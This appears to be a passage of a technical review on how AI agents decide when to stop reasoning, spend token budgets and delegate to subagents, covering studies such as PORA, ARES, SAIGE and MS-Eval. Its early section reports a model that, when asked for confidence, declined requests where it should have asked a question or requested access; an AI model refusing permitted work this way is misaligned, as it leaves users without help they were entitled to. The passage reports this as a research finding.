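| Give the net revenue for the second quarter | Nothing | Answer |
| Give the revenue for the second quarter | Whether the user means gross or net | Ask the user |
| Change a figure in the spreadsheet | Permission to edit it | Request access |
| Give fourth-quarter revenue using only this table | The data, which the rules don't allow the agent to look for | Decline |

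Unlu tested one model on 32 such requests, 24 of which lacked something. With ordinary instructions, the model went ahead on 41.7% of those 24. When the prompt listed the four possible responses and told the model to choose one, that fell to 8.3%, and the model picked the right response 91.7% of the time. A longer checklist did no better. When the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence, it didn't go ahead on any of the 24, but it picked the right response only 58.3% of the time, because it often declined when it should have asked a question or requested access. A single number didn't show why the model was unsure, as with the uncertainty signals whose meaning reversed between tasks.

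The improvement is probably smaller in real use. The model's session contained the correct labels, so Unlu treats the 91.7% as an upper limit. The scoring also differed between prompts. With ordinary instructions, a program looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any reply without one as a decision to go ahead, while the other prompts required the model to state its choice.

### Stopping when drafts stop changing

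In a writer-and-critic loop, one model run drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the writer revises. Such loops usually end after a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, ends them when the drafts stop changing in meaning. Each draft is converted into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The loop halts if the distance between successive embeddings stays below 0.06 for two rounds.

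A fuller version also has another model score each draft for qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the sources. Shrivastava describes it as halting once both meaning and quality have settled, but in the code printed in the paper, either signal is enough. These are the results on 60 questions that require combining several sources:

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
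|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Halt when the meaning settles | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Fuller version with quality scores | 2.4 | 129% more | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Highest-scoring draft, picked with hindsight | 2.7 | 170% more | 0.785 |

Scoring every draft used far more tokens than the shorter loop saved. The stopping rule that didn't use scores saved tokens, but always stopping after three rounds saved more, with no loss of quality. The first draft scored best among the practical options, although the difference could be due to chance. These questions have short answers, so there was little for revision to improve.

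Shrivastava takes the 0.785 as evidence that much better drafts exist and that no current rule can find them. Some of that gap may come from random variation in the judge's scores. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still exceed the average by about 0.11, almost the whole gap.

### Does no change mean no further value?

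In the earlier example, the 2,000-token check has a one-step VOC of zero because, whatever its result, the model has no other answer to switch to yet. The check's value comes entirely from the second step, when the model may replace a bad answer.

A rule that stops as soon as the answer stays the same would therefore stop the model right after the check. At c = 0.00002, the model would average 0.56, compared with 0.60 for skipping the check and about 0.69 for finishing. When the check has found a problem, the answer is unchanged, but its chance of being right has dropped from 60% to 20%. Another 4,000 tokens would then raise that chance by 50 percentage points, for a penalty of 0.08. Waiting for two unchanged rounds would avoid the mistake here, but not if the repair took three rounds.

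The rule may have stopped one of Shrivastava's runs too early. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The drafts barely changed in the third and fourth rounds, so the rule halted with a score of 0.62, but a later draft scored 0.66. That difference could be noise in the judging. Across all the questions, the changes shrank every round in only about 5% of runs, so a small change was often followed by a larger one. An embedding may also miss the change that matters most. Replacing "yes" with "no" in a 160-word answer can make it right while hardly altering the text.

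Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, model revision as a series of rounds, each with a fixed cost. Every draft gets a score, and the harness keeps the best one. If the expected improvement depends only on the best score so far and shrinks as that score rises, the optimal rule is to stop once the score reaches a fixed threshold. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, for the same reason as in Weitzman's box problem.

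Even under these conditions, a round without improvement isn't a reason to stop, because it leaves the best score unchanged. If another round was worthwhile before, it still is. Like Weitzman's rule in the bug-fixing example, Hammar and colleagues' model leaves out learning from failures, so two programs with the same score get the same decision, even if one has just had eight useless revisions.

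Their rule still did well on tasks where a language model revised programs to make them run faster and use less memory. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. The researchers set the threshold on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others, using three commercial models and four values for quality. In every combination, the rule earned more after costs than any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

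### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Needed during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token penalty in training (De Sabbata and colleagues) | Ability to retrain it | Questions with known answers | Nothing extra |
| OS-Pruner (Ehab and colleagues) | Hidden states | Answers graded after every paragraph, and new training for each price | An add-on for the current price |
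| BELT (Ni and colleagues) | Hidden states | Answers graded at intervals, and one trained probe | The probe and a token price |
| Abandoning attempts (Davidov and colleagues) | Hidden states | Complete runs with graded final answers | The probe and the value of quitting |
| Check before starting (Unlu) | Ordinary prompts | None | A list of possible responses |
| Halt when the meaning settles (Shrivastava) | Drafts only | Practice questions to set the distance threshold | An embedding program |
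| Score threshold (Hammar and colleagues) | Drafts only | Scored practice runs | A quality score after every round |

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide hidden states, so OS-Pruner, BELT and the quitting rule are mainly options for those companies and for users of open models. Everyone else has to rely on prompts, drafts and scores. A coding agent can often get a score from a test suite, as Hammar and colleagues did. But their tasks were single programs that came with tests and a reference solution, and a half-finished restructuring of a large codebase usually lacks these.

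## How should an agent spread a limited budget over many steps?

The rules for stopping a single line of reasoning compare the value of more tokens with a fixed penalty per token. An agent with one budget for a whole task must instead compare that value with what the same tokens could achieve later, because tokens it uses on this step won't be available for a harder one. But a little more thought before an edit may also prevent a mistake that would take far more tokens to repair.

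### What a unit of budget is worth

Suppose an agent has three steps left and a correct result is worth 1. Every step gets a basic amount of reasoning, and the agent has one spare block that it can add to any one of them. When it reaches a step, it learns whether using the block there would raise the chance of a correct result by 2 or by 10 percentage points. Beforehand, it considers both equally likely.

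The agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. There it has no reason to save the block, so it uses it and gains 0.06 on average. Keeping the block at the second step is therefore worth 0.06, so the agent should use it there for a gain of 0.10 but keep it if the gain is only 0.02. This averages 0.08, which is the value of keeping the block at the first step, so the agent should again use it only for a gain of 0.10. This policy gains 0.09 on average, compared with 0.06 for always using the block at the first step.

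The *shadow price* of a budget is what one more unit of it would be worth. These are the shadow prices in the example, if the agent can add at most one block to each step:

| Spare blocks | At step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should skip a gain of 0.02 at the first step if it has one or two spare blocks, but take it if it has three, because keeping a block back would then achieve nothing.

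The shadow price replaces c in the stopping rule. Unlike c, which comes from a provider's fees or a user's impatience, the shadow price depends on what the agent still has to do and changes at every step.

Extra thinking can also reduce the total budget an agent uses. Suppose one more block before an edit lowers the chance of a bad edit from 50% to 10%, and repairing a bad edit takes three blocks. The extra block then avoids 1.2 blocks of repair on average, so it is worth using even if the agent would have found and repaired every mistake anyway. A rule that counted only the tokens used at the current step would leave out the avoided repairs.

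Unlike the agent in the example, a coding agent doesn't know how many steps are left or how useful thinking is likely to be in each, so it needs a way to estimate both.

### Learning from paired runs

One way to measure the benefit of longer thinking is to finish the task both with and without it. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. In its main setup, the agent has a total of 8,192 tokens for at most 20 rounds, and before each action it gets either a short allowance of 128 reasoning tokens or a long one of 1,024. Short reasoning in all 20 rounds would use 2,560 tokens, leaving enough to switch six rounds to the long allowance.

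Training goes like this:

1. The researchers save the complete state of a training run just before an action, including the conversation, the environment and the remaining budget.
2. They restore that state in two separate copies. For the next action, the agent gets the short allowance in one copy and the long allowance in the other.
3. Both copies run to the end of the task, with the same rule choosing all later allowances.
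4. The researchers record how much better the final result was with long reasoning and how much total processing it saved, counting later searches, repairs and failed requests.
5. They train a small controller to predict both differences from what the agent could see at the saved state, such as failed tool calls, missing information and changes it still had to make.

They can then collect new pairs with the trained controller choosing the later allowances, because better choices later change what saved budget is worth.

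During a real task, the agent doesn't run both copies. The controller calculates a score and chooses long reasoning if it is zero or more:

score = quality gain + 0.05 × processing saved − p₁ × strain − p₂ × shortfall

The controller predicts the quality gain and the processing saved. With a weight of 0.05, halving the total processing counts as much as raising the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Strain is the extra 896 tokens divided by the remaining budget, times the share of the remaining rounds that come after this one. Shortfall is how many tokens short the agent would be if it used short reasoning in every later round, divided by the original budget. The coefficients p₁ and p₂ both start at 0.05, and training adjusts them.

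At the start of a task, the strain is about 0.10 and there is no shortfall. With 2,000 tokens and ten rounds left, the strain is 0.40 and the shortfall is 0.02. With the starting weights, the controller would deduct about 0.005 at the start and 0.021 later. A predicted gain of one percentage point, or 0.01, would therefore justify long reasoning at the start but not later.

These deductions only approximate shadow prices, since nobody works out what the saved tokens would achieve. The predictions they correct also already include some of the effect of using up tokens, because both copies had to finish the task with their remaining budget. If long reasoning left too little for later steps, the final result reflected that.

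### What the learned choices gained

The researchers tested PORA on tasks in simulated phone and web apps (AppWorld), on questions about earlier conversations that the agent had to answer from a memory store, and on programming, customer service and mathematics. The memory store held separate records, a collection searchable by similarity, or one running summary. They compared PORA with six other methods and, in most settings, with the same agent always using one allowance:

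| Task | Best other method | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 27.3% | – | – | 30.9% |
| Memory, separate records | 44.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, similarity search | 49.7% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 63.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 73.0% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
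| Mathematics | 95.6% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On the memory tasks, PORA beat the best other method by 17.4 to 32.9 percentage points, but most of that lead didn't come from spreading the budget. With separate records, the same agent led by 29.7 points when it always used the short thinking allowance, so choosing between allowances added only 3.2. Choosing added more with similarity search, where PORA beat the better of the two fixed allowances by 6.5 points. With a running summary, the agent answered 130 of the 155 questions correctly when it always used the long allowance, compared with 126 for PORA.

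PORA's savings are more convincing than its gains in accuracy. On programming, it solved 93 of 126 problems, compared with 92 for always using long reasoning, and used 50.6% fewer tokens. On mathematics, it solved 477 of 500, compared with 475, and made 31.2% fewer model requests.

In the mathematics test, the agent writes a draft, and the controller either accepts it or asks for one revision. No steps follow, so there is no budget to share between steps and both deductions are zero. PORA accepted more than half of the drafts with no loss in performance. This is good evidence that a controller can learn when one more computation is worthwhile, but it isn't evidence for the budget prices.

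The evidence that the prices help is mixed. When Yan and colleagues replayed 6,245 recorded AppWorld decisions, removing the price terms changed only three final allowances, while removing the predicted quality gain changed 1,002. On the similarity-search memory, halving both prices lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. These differences could be due to chance, because the 155 questions share only five conversation histories.

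The small amount of training data is another concern. The AppWorld and memory controllers each learned from at most two dozen pairs. The last round of AppWorld training used ten pairs, and the final result differed in only two of them. The programming controller had far more examples, from 400 older problems, and there the researchers could show that the learning mattered. The controller solved 93 problems, but only 83 when they shuffled the recorded differences among the training states.

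PORA also helped less with other models. With Mistral Small 3.2, it beat both fixed allowances on two of the memory tasks but scored 2.6 points below always thinking long with a running summary. With Phi-4, tested only on separate records, it did slightly worse than either fixed allowance.

### Asking a model what each option is worth

Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent (September 2026) learns nothing in advance. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, split the agent into workers, which do the task, and a controller, which decides what the workers should do next. A worker can be a single model call or a coding agent that makes many calls. In each cycle, the controller goes through four stages:

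- *Assess*: it reads the workers' new results and updates a short account of what the run has achieved.
- *Propose*: it lists possible next pieces of work. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't leave out expensive ideas.
- *Evaluate*: it sees the budget, weighs each option's expected gain against its cost, and rates it as high, medium or low value.
- *Dispatch*: it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results they will see, or submits an answer.

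In the evaluate stage, the model generates a written judgement from a prompt about gains and costs. This resembles a VOC calculation, but the stage doesn't compute a VOC. Dahal and colleagues describe it as a qualitative assessment and distinguish it from a learned estimator.

They tested the agent on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and from watching it run. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. Their main comparison was with a direct controller that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, with the whole history in front of it. These are the results with up to 1,200 model calls per task:

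| Model | Meta-Reasoning Agent | Direct control | The model company's own coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 63.7% | 58.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 46.9% | – |

The agents had the same limit, but with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them. This is because its ProgramBench instructions require the controller to continue while budget remains if "one more worker dispatch [would] add more than nothing". That rule makes sense when the budget is fixed, but not when the user pays for every call.

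The better scores came only partly from more calls. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, direct control with Opus 4.8 went from using 376 calls to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also gave later workers more of the earlier results to build on.

It isn't clear how much the valuation stage contributed, because the two controllers differed in their stages, their access to stored results and how they kept track of the run, all at once. The researchers did test how well the controller judged finished work. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof by Gemini, the controller's verdicts ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time, while the workers' own confidence did so 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Being able to recognise a good proof is useful for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't show that the controller can predict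 which piece of work will help next.

### When planning uses up the budget

The controller and its workers draw calls from the same budget. In each cycle, the Meta-Reasoning Agent makes at least four calls before any worker starts. Suppose the budget is 25 calls and each cycle runs two workers that make one call each. The Meta-Reasoning Agent then uses at least six calls per cycle, so it can run at most eight workers. A direct controller uses three calls per cycle, so it can run 16.

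The results reflect this overhead. With a limit of 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, about six points below direct control, and was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5. With a limit of 1,200 calls, it outscored direct control with both models.

Extra deliberation sometimes hurt performance for another reason. On chess problems, the agent did worse than direct control, and a first look at some of the runs suggested that it kept reconsidering correct answers until it abandoned them.

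### Learning without running every task twice

PORA needs two runs to the end of the task for every example, and an environment that the researchers can copy. They can't restore the state of the world after an agent has sent an email, for example. Other methods use signals that are easier to obtain, but each leaves something out.

*ARES* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to choose low, medium or high reasoning effort before each step. The training labels come from a successful run at high effort. At each step of that run, the agent tries each effort level three times, and the label is the lowest level that reproduced the original action all three times. The agent never has to finish the task again, so labeling a 40-step run takes 360 single steps, while PORA's method would take up to 1,640. But the labels don't depend on the remaining budget, and any different action counts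 as a mistake, even if it would have worked.

A later stage of training partly corrects this by rewarding the effort-choosing model for whole successful tasks, minus a penalty for effort. On customer service tasks in a simulated shop, this stage raised the success rate from 54.8% to 58.5%. Always choosing high effort also scored 54.8%, and the trained model used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than that. On airline tasks, the trained model scored 42.0%, no better than always choosing medium effort, and used about a third more tokens.

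TAB, another 2026 method, learns how many tokens to give each turn under a limit for the whole task. According to Yan and colleagues, every choice in a run shares credit for the run's overall result. This makes it hard to learn from a good choice in a run that failed for other reasons.

Reasoning can also stay useful for many steps. A plan written at turn 3 may still guide the agent at turn 9, so the agent needn't think again in between. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, look for unnecessary reasoning in recorded runs. They delete the reasoning at one turn and check how this changes the probability the model assigns to the recorded actions at that turn and every later one. If no action becomes much less likely, they leave the reasoning out and move to the next turn. This takes no new runs because the model only scores actions it has already produced.

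On four benchmarks, models trained this way used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than models with standard training and succeeded about as often. However, the check only preserves what the agent already did, so it can't show that longer thinking would have led to a better action.

Researchers can also train the agent itself to stay within a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of rewarding small models for this. One method penalizes overspending, with a separate penalty for each budget size that rises if the agent often exceeds that budget. Because the penalties are separate, the agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping within generous ones. The penalty resembles a shadow price, but it applies to breaking the limit instead of to each unit used.

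Combining this learned penalty with a penalty for the amount by which a run exceeded its budget came closest overall to the best method at each budget, averaging 2.9 percentage points below it. Giving no reward to runs that went over budget was almost as good, at 3.3 points below. Some of the trained agents also learned to do more in each step. They made about 1.9 requests to apps per step with a limit of ten steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32.

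### Budgets for searches and other tools

An agent that searches the web may have a limited number of searches. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate limits on searches and page visits. Simply showing Gemini 2.5 Pro how many calls it had left helped. With this display and a limit of ten calls per tool, it answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly, about the same as the 12.6% it answered with a limit of 100 and no display, and the cost per question fell from 9.9 to 6.8 cents.

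The fuller system, BATS, also uses the remaining budget to decide what to do after checking a proposed answer against each condition in the question. If the answer fails a condition, or if too little budget remains to resolve the uncertainty, BATS drops that line of search and tries another. If the answer looks promising but some conditions are still unchecked, BATS continues the same line of search. With 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly.

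Much of that came from using the whole budget. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%. With the extra searches, it found better answers and then selected them in a later comparison. However, BATS does not penalize calls, and like the Meta-Reasoning Agent, it relies on prompts to judge what is worth doing.

### Is it better to learn the value or ask for it?

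Yang and colleagues compared both approaches directly. They let GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro choose the effort for each step from a prompt, with no special training, while a smaller model did the actual work. These are the results on the shop tasks:

| How the agent chose its effort | Success rate | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 35.0% | 223 |
| Prompted GPT-5 | 40.0% | 1,148 |
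| Prompted Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 1,115 |
| Always medium | 47.3% | 1,198 |
| ARES, trained on step labels | 54.8% | 5,677 |
| ARES, also trained on whole tasks | 58.5% | 4,141 |
| Always high | 54.8% | 8,756 |

The prompted models did no better than always choosing medium effort. On a set of web-browsing tasks, they did slightly worse and used about twice as many tokens, not counting those they used to choose the effort levels. So a strong model can't judge from general knowledge alone how much thinking another model needs at a particular step. Newer models may be better at this, but the comparison is a good reason to test any prompted valuation against a fixed setting.

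Most of the cost of learning a controller comes before its first real task. If about half of all runs succeed and the two runs in a pair are independent, the average difference over 24 pairs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 800 pairs, or up to 1,600 runs. If the resulting controller then halved the cost of each task, it would pay for itself after about 3,200 tasks. Fewer pairs may be needed because copies that share the same history tend to end the same way, but learning how the gain varies from one state to another takes more. A company that runs the same kind of task every day could easily recover the expense, but someone with one unusual project could not. PORA needs a newly trained controller for each kind of task.

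Once trained, a controller like PORA's takes very little computation to run. It has fewer than 5,000 parameters, while the models it controls have billions. On AppWorld, the separate program that turns text into the controller's input processed less than 4% of the total tokens.

Prompting needs no training data and works on a new task immediately, but it adds model calls to every cycle. The share of calls spent on control depends on the size of each piece of work. If four control calls direct a worker that makes one call, 80% of the calls go to control. If they direct a coding agent that makes 60 calls, the share is about 6%. Prompted valuation is therefore easier to justify for choosing the next large piece of work than for choosing how long to think before each action.

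## When is another subagent worth its cost?

A subagent is worth starting if the expected improvement in the final result outweighs the resources required. These include everything the subagent's run uses, plus the tokens the orchestrator uses to write the instructions and read the report. The subagent can improve the result by making another attempt at a task that earlier attempts might fail, or by taking on a separate part of the work.

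### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose an orchestrator must decide how many subagents to start at once on a task that is worth 1 if completed. Each subagent costs 0.05 and succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and a test reliably shows whether its attempt worked. The nth subagent helps only if the other n − 1 all fail, so it raises the chance of success by 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

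Now suppose instead that half of all tasks are impossible for these subagents, perhaps because they all lack the same piece of information, and that each attempt at the other half succeeds with probability 0.6. A single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but attempt number n adds only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹. These are the gains to compare with the price of 0.05:

| Attempt | Gain if attempts are independent | Gain if half the tasks are impossible |
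|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.0504 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.001 |

If attempts are independent, making six is best, though the sixth is only just worthwhile. The average net value is then 0.58. If half the tasks are impossible, only two attempts are worth making, and the average net value is 0.32. In that case, an orchestrator that wrongly assumed independence would start six subagents, expecting 0.58, but would average 0.20.

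Running two attempts on each of a set of past tasks would reveal this mistake. Both attempts would succeed on 9% of tasks if they were independent, and on 18% if half the tasks were impossible. Single attempts wouldn't reveal it, because they succeed 30% of the time in both cases.

A different kind of subagent can be worth much more than another copy. Suppose a second model has the same success rates as the first, but whether a task is impossible for one is independent of whether it is impossible for the other. After two attempts by the first model, a third by the same model raises the chance of at least one success by 0.048. An attempt by the second model raises it by 0.174, because the first two attempts both fail 58% of the time and the second model then succeeds 30% of the time.

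The best number of attempts also depends on how hard the task is. If independent attempts succeed 80% of the time, only the first two are worth 0.05 each, because a third would add little. If they succeed 4% of the time, even the first isn't worth 0.05.

### Paying for speed

The orchestrator could also start subagents one at a time, deciding after each result whether to start another. If attempts are independent and the success rate is known, each new attempt after a failure is still worth 0.3, so under Weitzman's rule the orchestrator should continue until one succeeds. This takes 3.3 attempts on average and leaves an expected net value of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for starting six at once.

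If half the tasks may be impossible, each failure makes it more likely that the current task is impossible. The next attempt is worth 0.17 after one failure, 0.08 after two and 0.04 after three, so the orchestrator should stop after the third failure. This gives an average net value of 0.35, slightly more than starting two attempts at once. *BEACON* (2025) similarly learns from repeated answers by one language model, updating its estimate of the possible scores after each answer and stopping when further sampling no longer seems worthwhile.

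Starting subagents one at a time therefore saves money, and the reason to run them in parallel is to save time. Suppose the orchestrator starts independent attempts in groups of a fixed size until one succeeds, and every round of waiting lowers the value of the result. These are the average values after all costs:

| Value lost per round of waiting | One at a time | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
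| 0 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Running two subagents at a time is better than running one when each round of waiting loses more than about 0.02. Groups of six are too large even when each round loses 0.10.

When subagents do different parts of a task, money and time also add up differently. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defines the money cost as the sum over all agents and the elapsed time as that of the slowest chain of agents that must run one after another. If three subagents run side by side for 10, 12 and 30 minutes, the user pays for 52 minutes of work and waits 30, so shortening the 10-minute run would save money but no time.

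Their system, LAMaS, penalises slowness mainly in the agents on or near that longest chain. On school mathematics, it took 11.7 seconds per question, while the fastest of three other trained multi-agent systems took 32.3 seconds at about the same accuracy. A single model call took 5.4 seconds and was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for LAMaS. LAMaS cost about a twentieth of a cent more per question, so each additional right answer cost roughly 0.8 cents and added about 100 seconds of waiting.

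LAMaS can also cancel unfinished agents during a run. Each time an agent finishes, a small network predicts whether stopping now would score better than letting all the others finish. Its inputs are the question, the share of agents that are done and how many of their answers agree. Shi and colleagues trained it on runs in which every agent finished, so they could calculate what stopping at each point would have achieved. Like the quitting rule of Davidov and colleagues, this method compares stopping now with never stopping early, and leaves out the option of waiting for one more result.

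Running more subagents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight types. The orchestrators could only delegate, and all of them chose subagents from the same pool of models. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to waiting and repeated work.

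### Dividing a task between subagents

A subagent can also save money by working from a shorter record. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that rereading the existing record made up as much as 73% of the cost of long agent runs. They had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on, then recalculated the cost as if each independent subtask had carried only its own history. This would have saved 2% in the shortest runs and 30% in the longest. The recalculation assumes that the agents would have taken the same steps, and it doesn't account for the tokens needed to brief a subagent or the possibility that the briefing leaves out something the subagent needs.

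*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of dependency to decide where to divide a task. It represents a run as a graph, with a line between two steps if the later one depends on the earlier. A *bridge* is a line whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts. At a bridge, one part of the work needs only a single result from the other, so a short message is enough for a subagent to take over.

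For example, suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A single agent rereads 190,000 tokens. If a bridge divides the run in the middle, two agents taking ten steps each reread 100,000 tokens, including 10,000 because the second agent rereads the one shared result at every step. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the total. But the proof requires knowing the whole run in advance, and an orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be.

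Their method, SAIGE, makes this guess during the run and starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. They compared it with a single agent and with three general-purpose methods for organising several agents. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Task | One agent | Best of the three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
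| Research reports | 51.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday office tasks | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna. Subagents generally didn't help in the programming runs, which had few bridges, but they did help in the research and office tasks, which had more. This fits the theory, although Yuan and colleagues counted the bridges after the runs, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

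Allowing more agents didn't reliably help. When the maximum rose from four to six, the score fell from 55.2 to 53.7 on research reports and from 71.8 to 64.0 on office tasks, while input tokens roughly doubled. Letting subagents start their own also lowered both scores. The office tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, which would divide them into about four parts, so a fifth or sixth agent may have had nothing separate to do.

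SAIGE's savings are less clear than its scores. On research reports, it read slightly fewer tokens than a single agent but wrote 20 million instead of 7 million. At the prices Park and colleagues list for GPT-6.1 Sol, the extra 13 million would cost as much as rereading 1.3 billion stored tokens. SAIGE's main agent also waits while a subagent works, so the method shortens the record but doesn't save time by running agents in parallel.

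An earlier, larger comparison also found that whether a team helps depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. On financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, a team with an orchestrator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on Plancraft, the crafting game where extra computation also hurt performance in the DIAL experiments. Agents working independently lowered the score by 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that everyone could already see.

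The change averaged −0.3% across all the teams and benchmarks. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. One possible reason, as in the example with repeated attempts, is that a high success rate leaves few failures for other agents to prevent.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team had less. Their results show whether a fixed budget is better split among several agents or given to one. A user who can add a subagent without taking computation from the others may benefit even where splitting a fixed budget would hurt. Kim and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used only 20 tasks for each combination on the two programming benchmarks.

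The orchestrator also has to combine the subagents' results. In SwarmBench, a model graded orchestrators on dividing the work, assigning it and combining the results, and they scored lowest on combining. On five of the eight task types, spending more didn't reliably improve the result. SwarmBench can't show whether the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, needed subagents at all, because the benchmark's single-agent tests used only the weaker models from the subagent pool.

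### Do agents delegate at the right times?

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested this on 166 workplace tasks. Annotators had decided beforehand that subagents would help with 89 of them and that the main agent could handle the other 77 efficiently by itself. These are the shares of each group on which the models started subagents:

| Model | Tasks where subagents should help | Tasks where they aren't needed |
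|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20% | 9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and did not usefully distinguish between the two groups. Compared with working alone, it spent $4.20 more per task and succeeded less often. Qwen3.8-Max spent $1.00 more per task and raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, which works out to about $9.80 for each additional success. Kimi K3 raised its success rate by the same amount while spending $0.40 less per task.

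The annotators looked for opportunities to work in parallel and keep records short, but they didn't set a price, so their labels don't show when a subagent is worth its cost. When Ding and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model the annotators' plans to follow, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. It took about 13% fewer steps by their measure of speed but cost about 3.2 times as much, so even good delegation was worthwhile only for a user in a hurry.

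Some of the apparent benefits did not come from subagents. Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the version that could use subagents did better than the single agent, but in 305 of those the main agent hadn't started any. The different instructions may have helped, or that run may have gone better by chance.

How readily a model delegates also depends on the harness's instructions. The main agents in MS-Eval received rules for delegation and worked examples. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to run a language model profitably on rented hardware. Both could use subagents, but neither did. When the instructions required at least five subagent tasks, the runs cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much. In one of these runs, the agent gave 18 subagents small, separate pieces to improve. The subagents accounted for about two thirds of the run's cost, and much of their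 work never reached the server.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) likewise attributes heavy delegation on accounting tasks to the habits of particular models. Claude Fable 5 started 4.9 subagents per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than one. Yet Fable's score changed by less than a point in the harness where it delegated this heavily. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents generally start more subagents on harder tasks. This is sensible if the harder tasks have more separate parts, but wasteful if they are hard because they require one long sequence of correct steps.

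Measuring tokens per agent can make a large team look efficient, but users pay for the total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the total kept rising. If four agents used 150,000 tokens each and eight used 100,000 each, the larger team would use fewer tokens per agent but cost a third more. It would have to produce a better or faster result to justify the extra cost.

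### Subagents that start subagents

When subagents can start others, the resources a subagent uses include those used by all of its descendants. The next few paragraphs derive limits from simple assumptions, not from findings about deployed systems.

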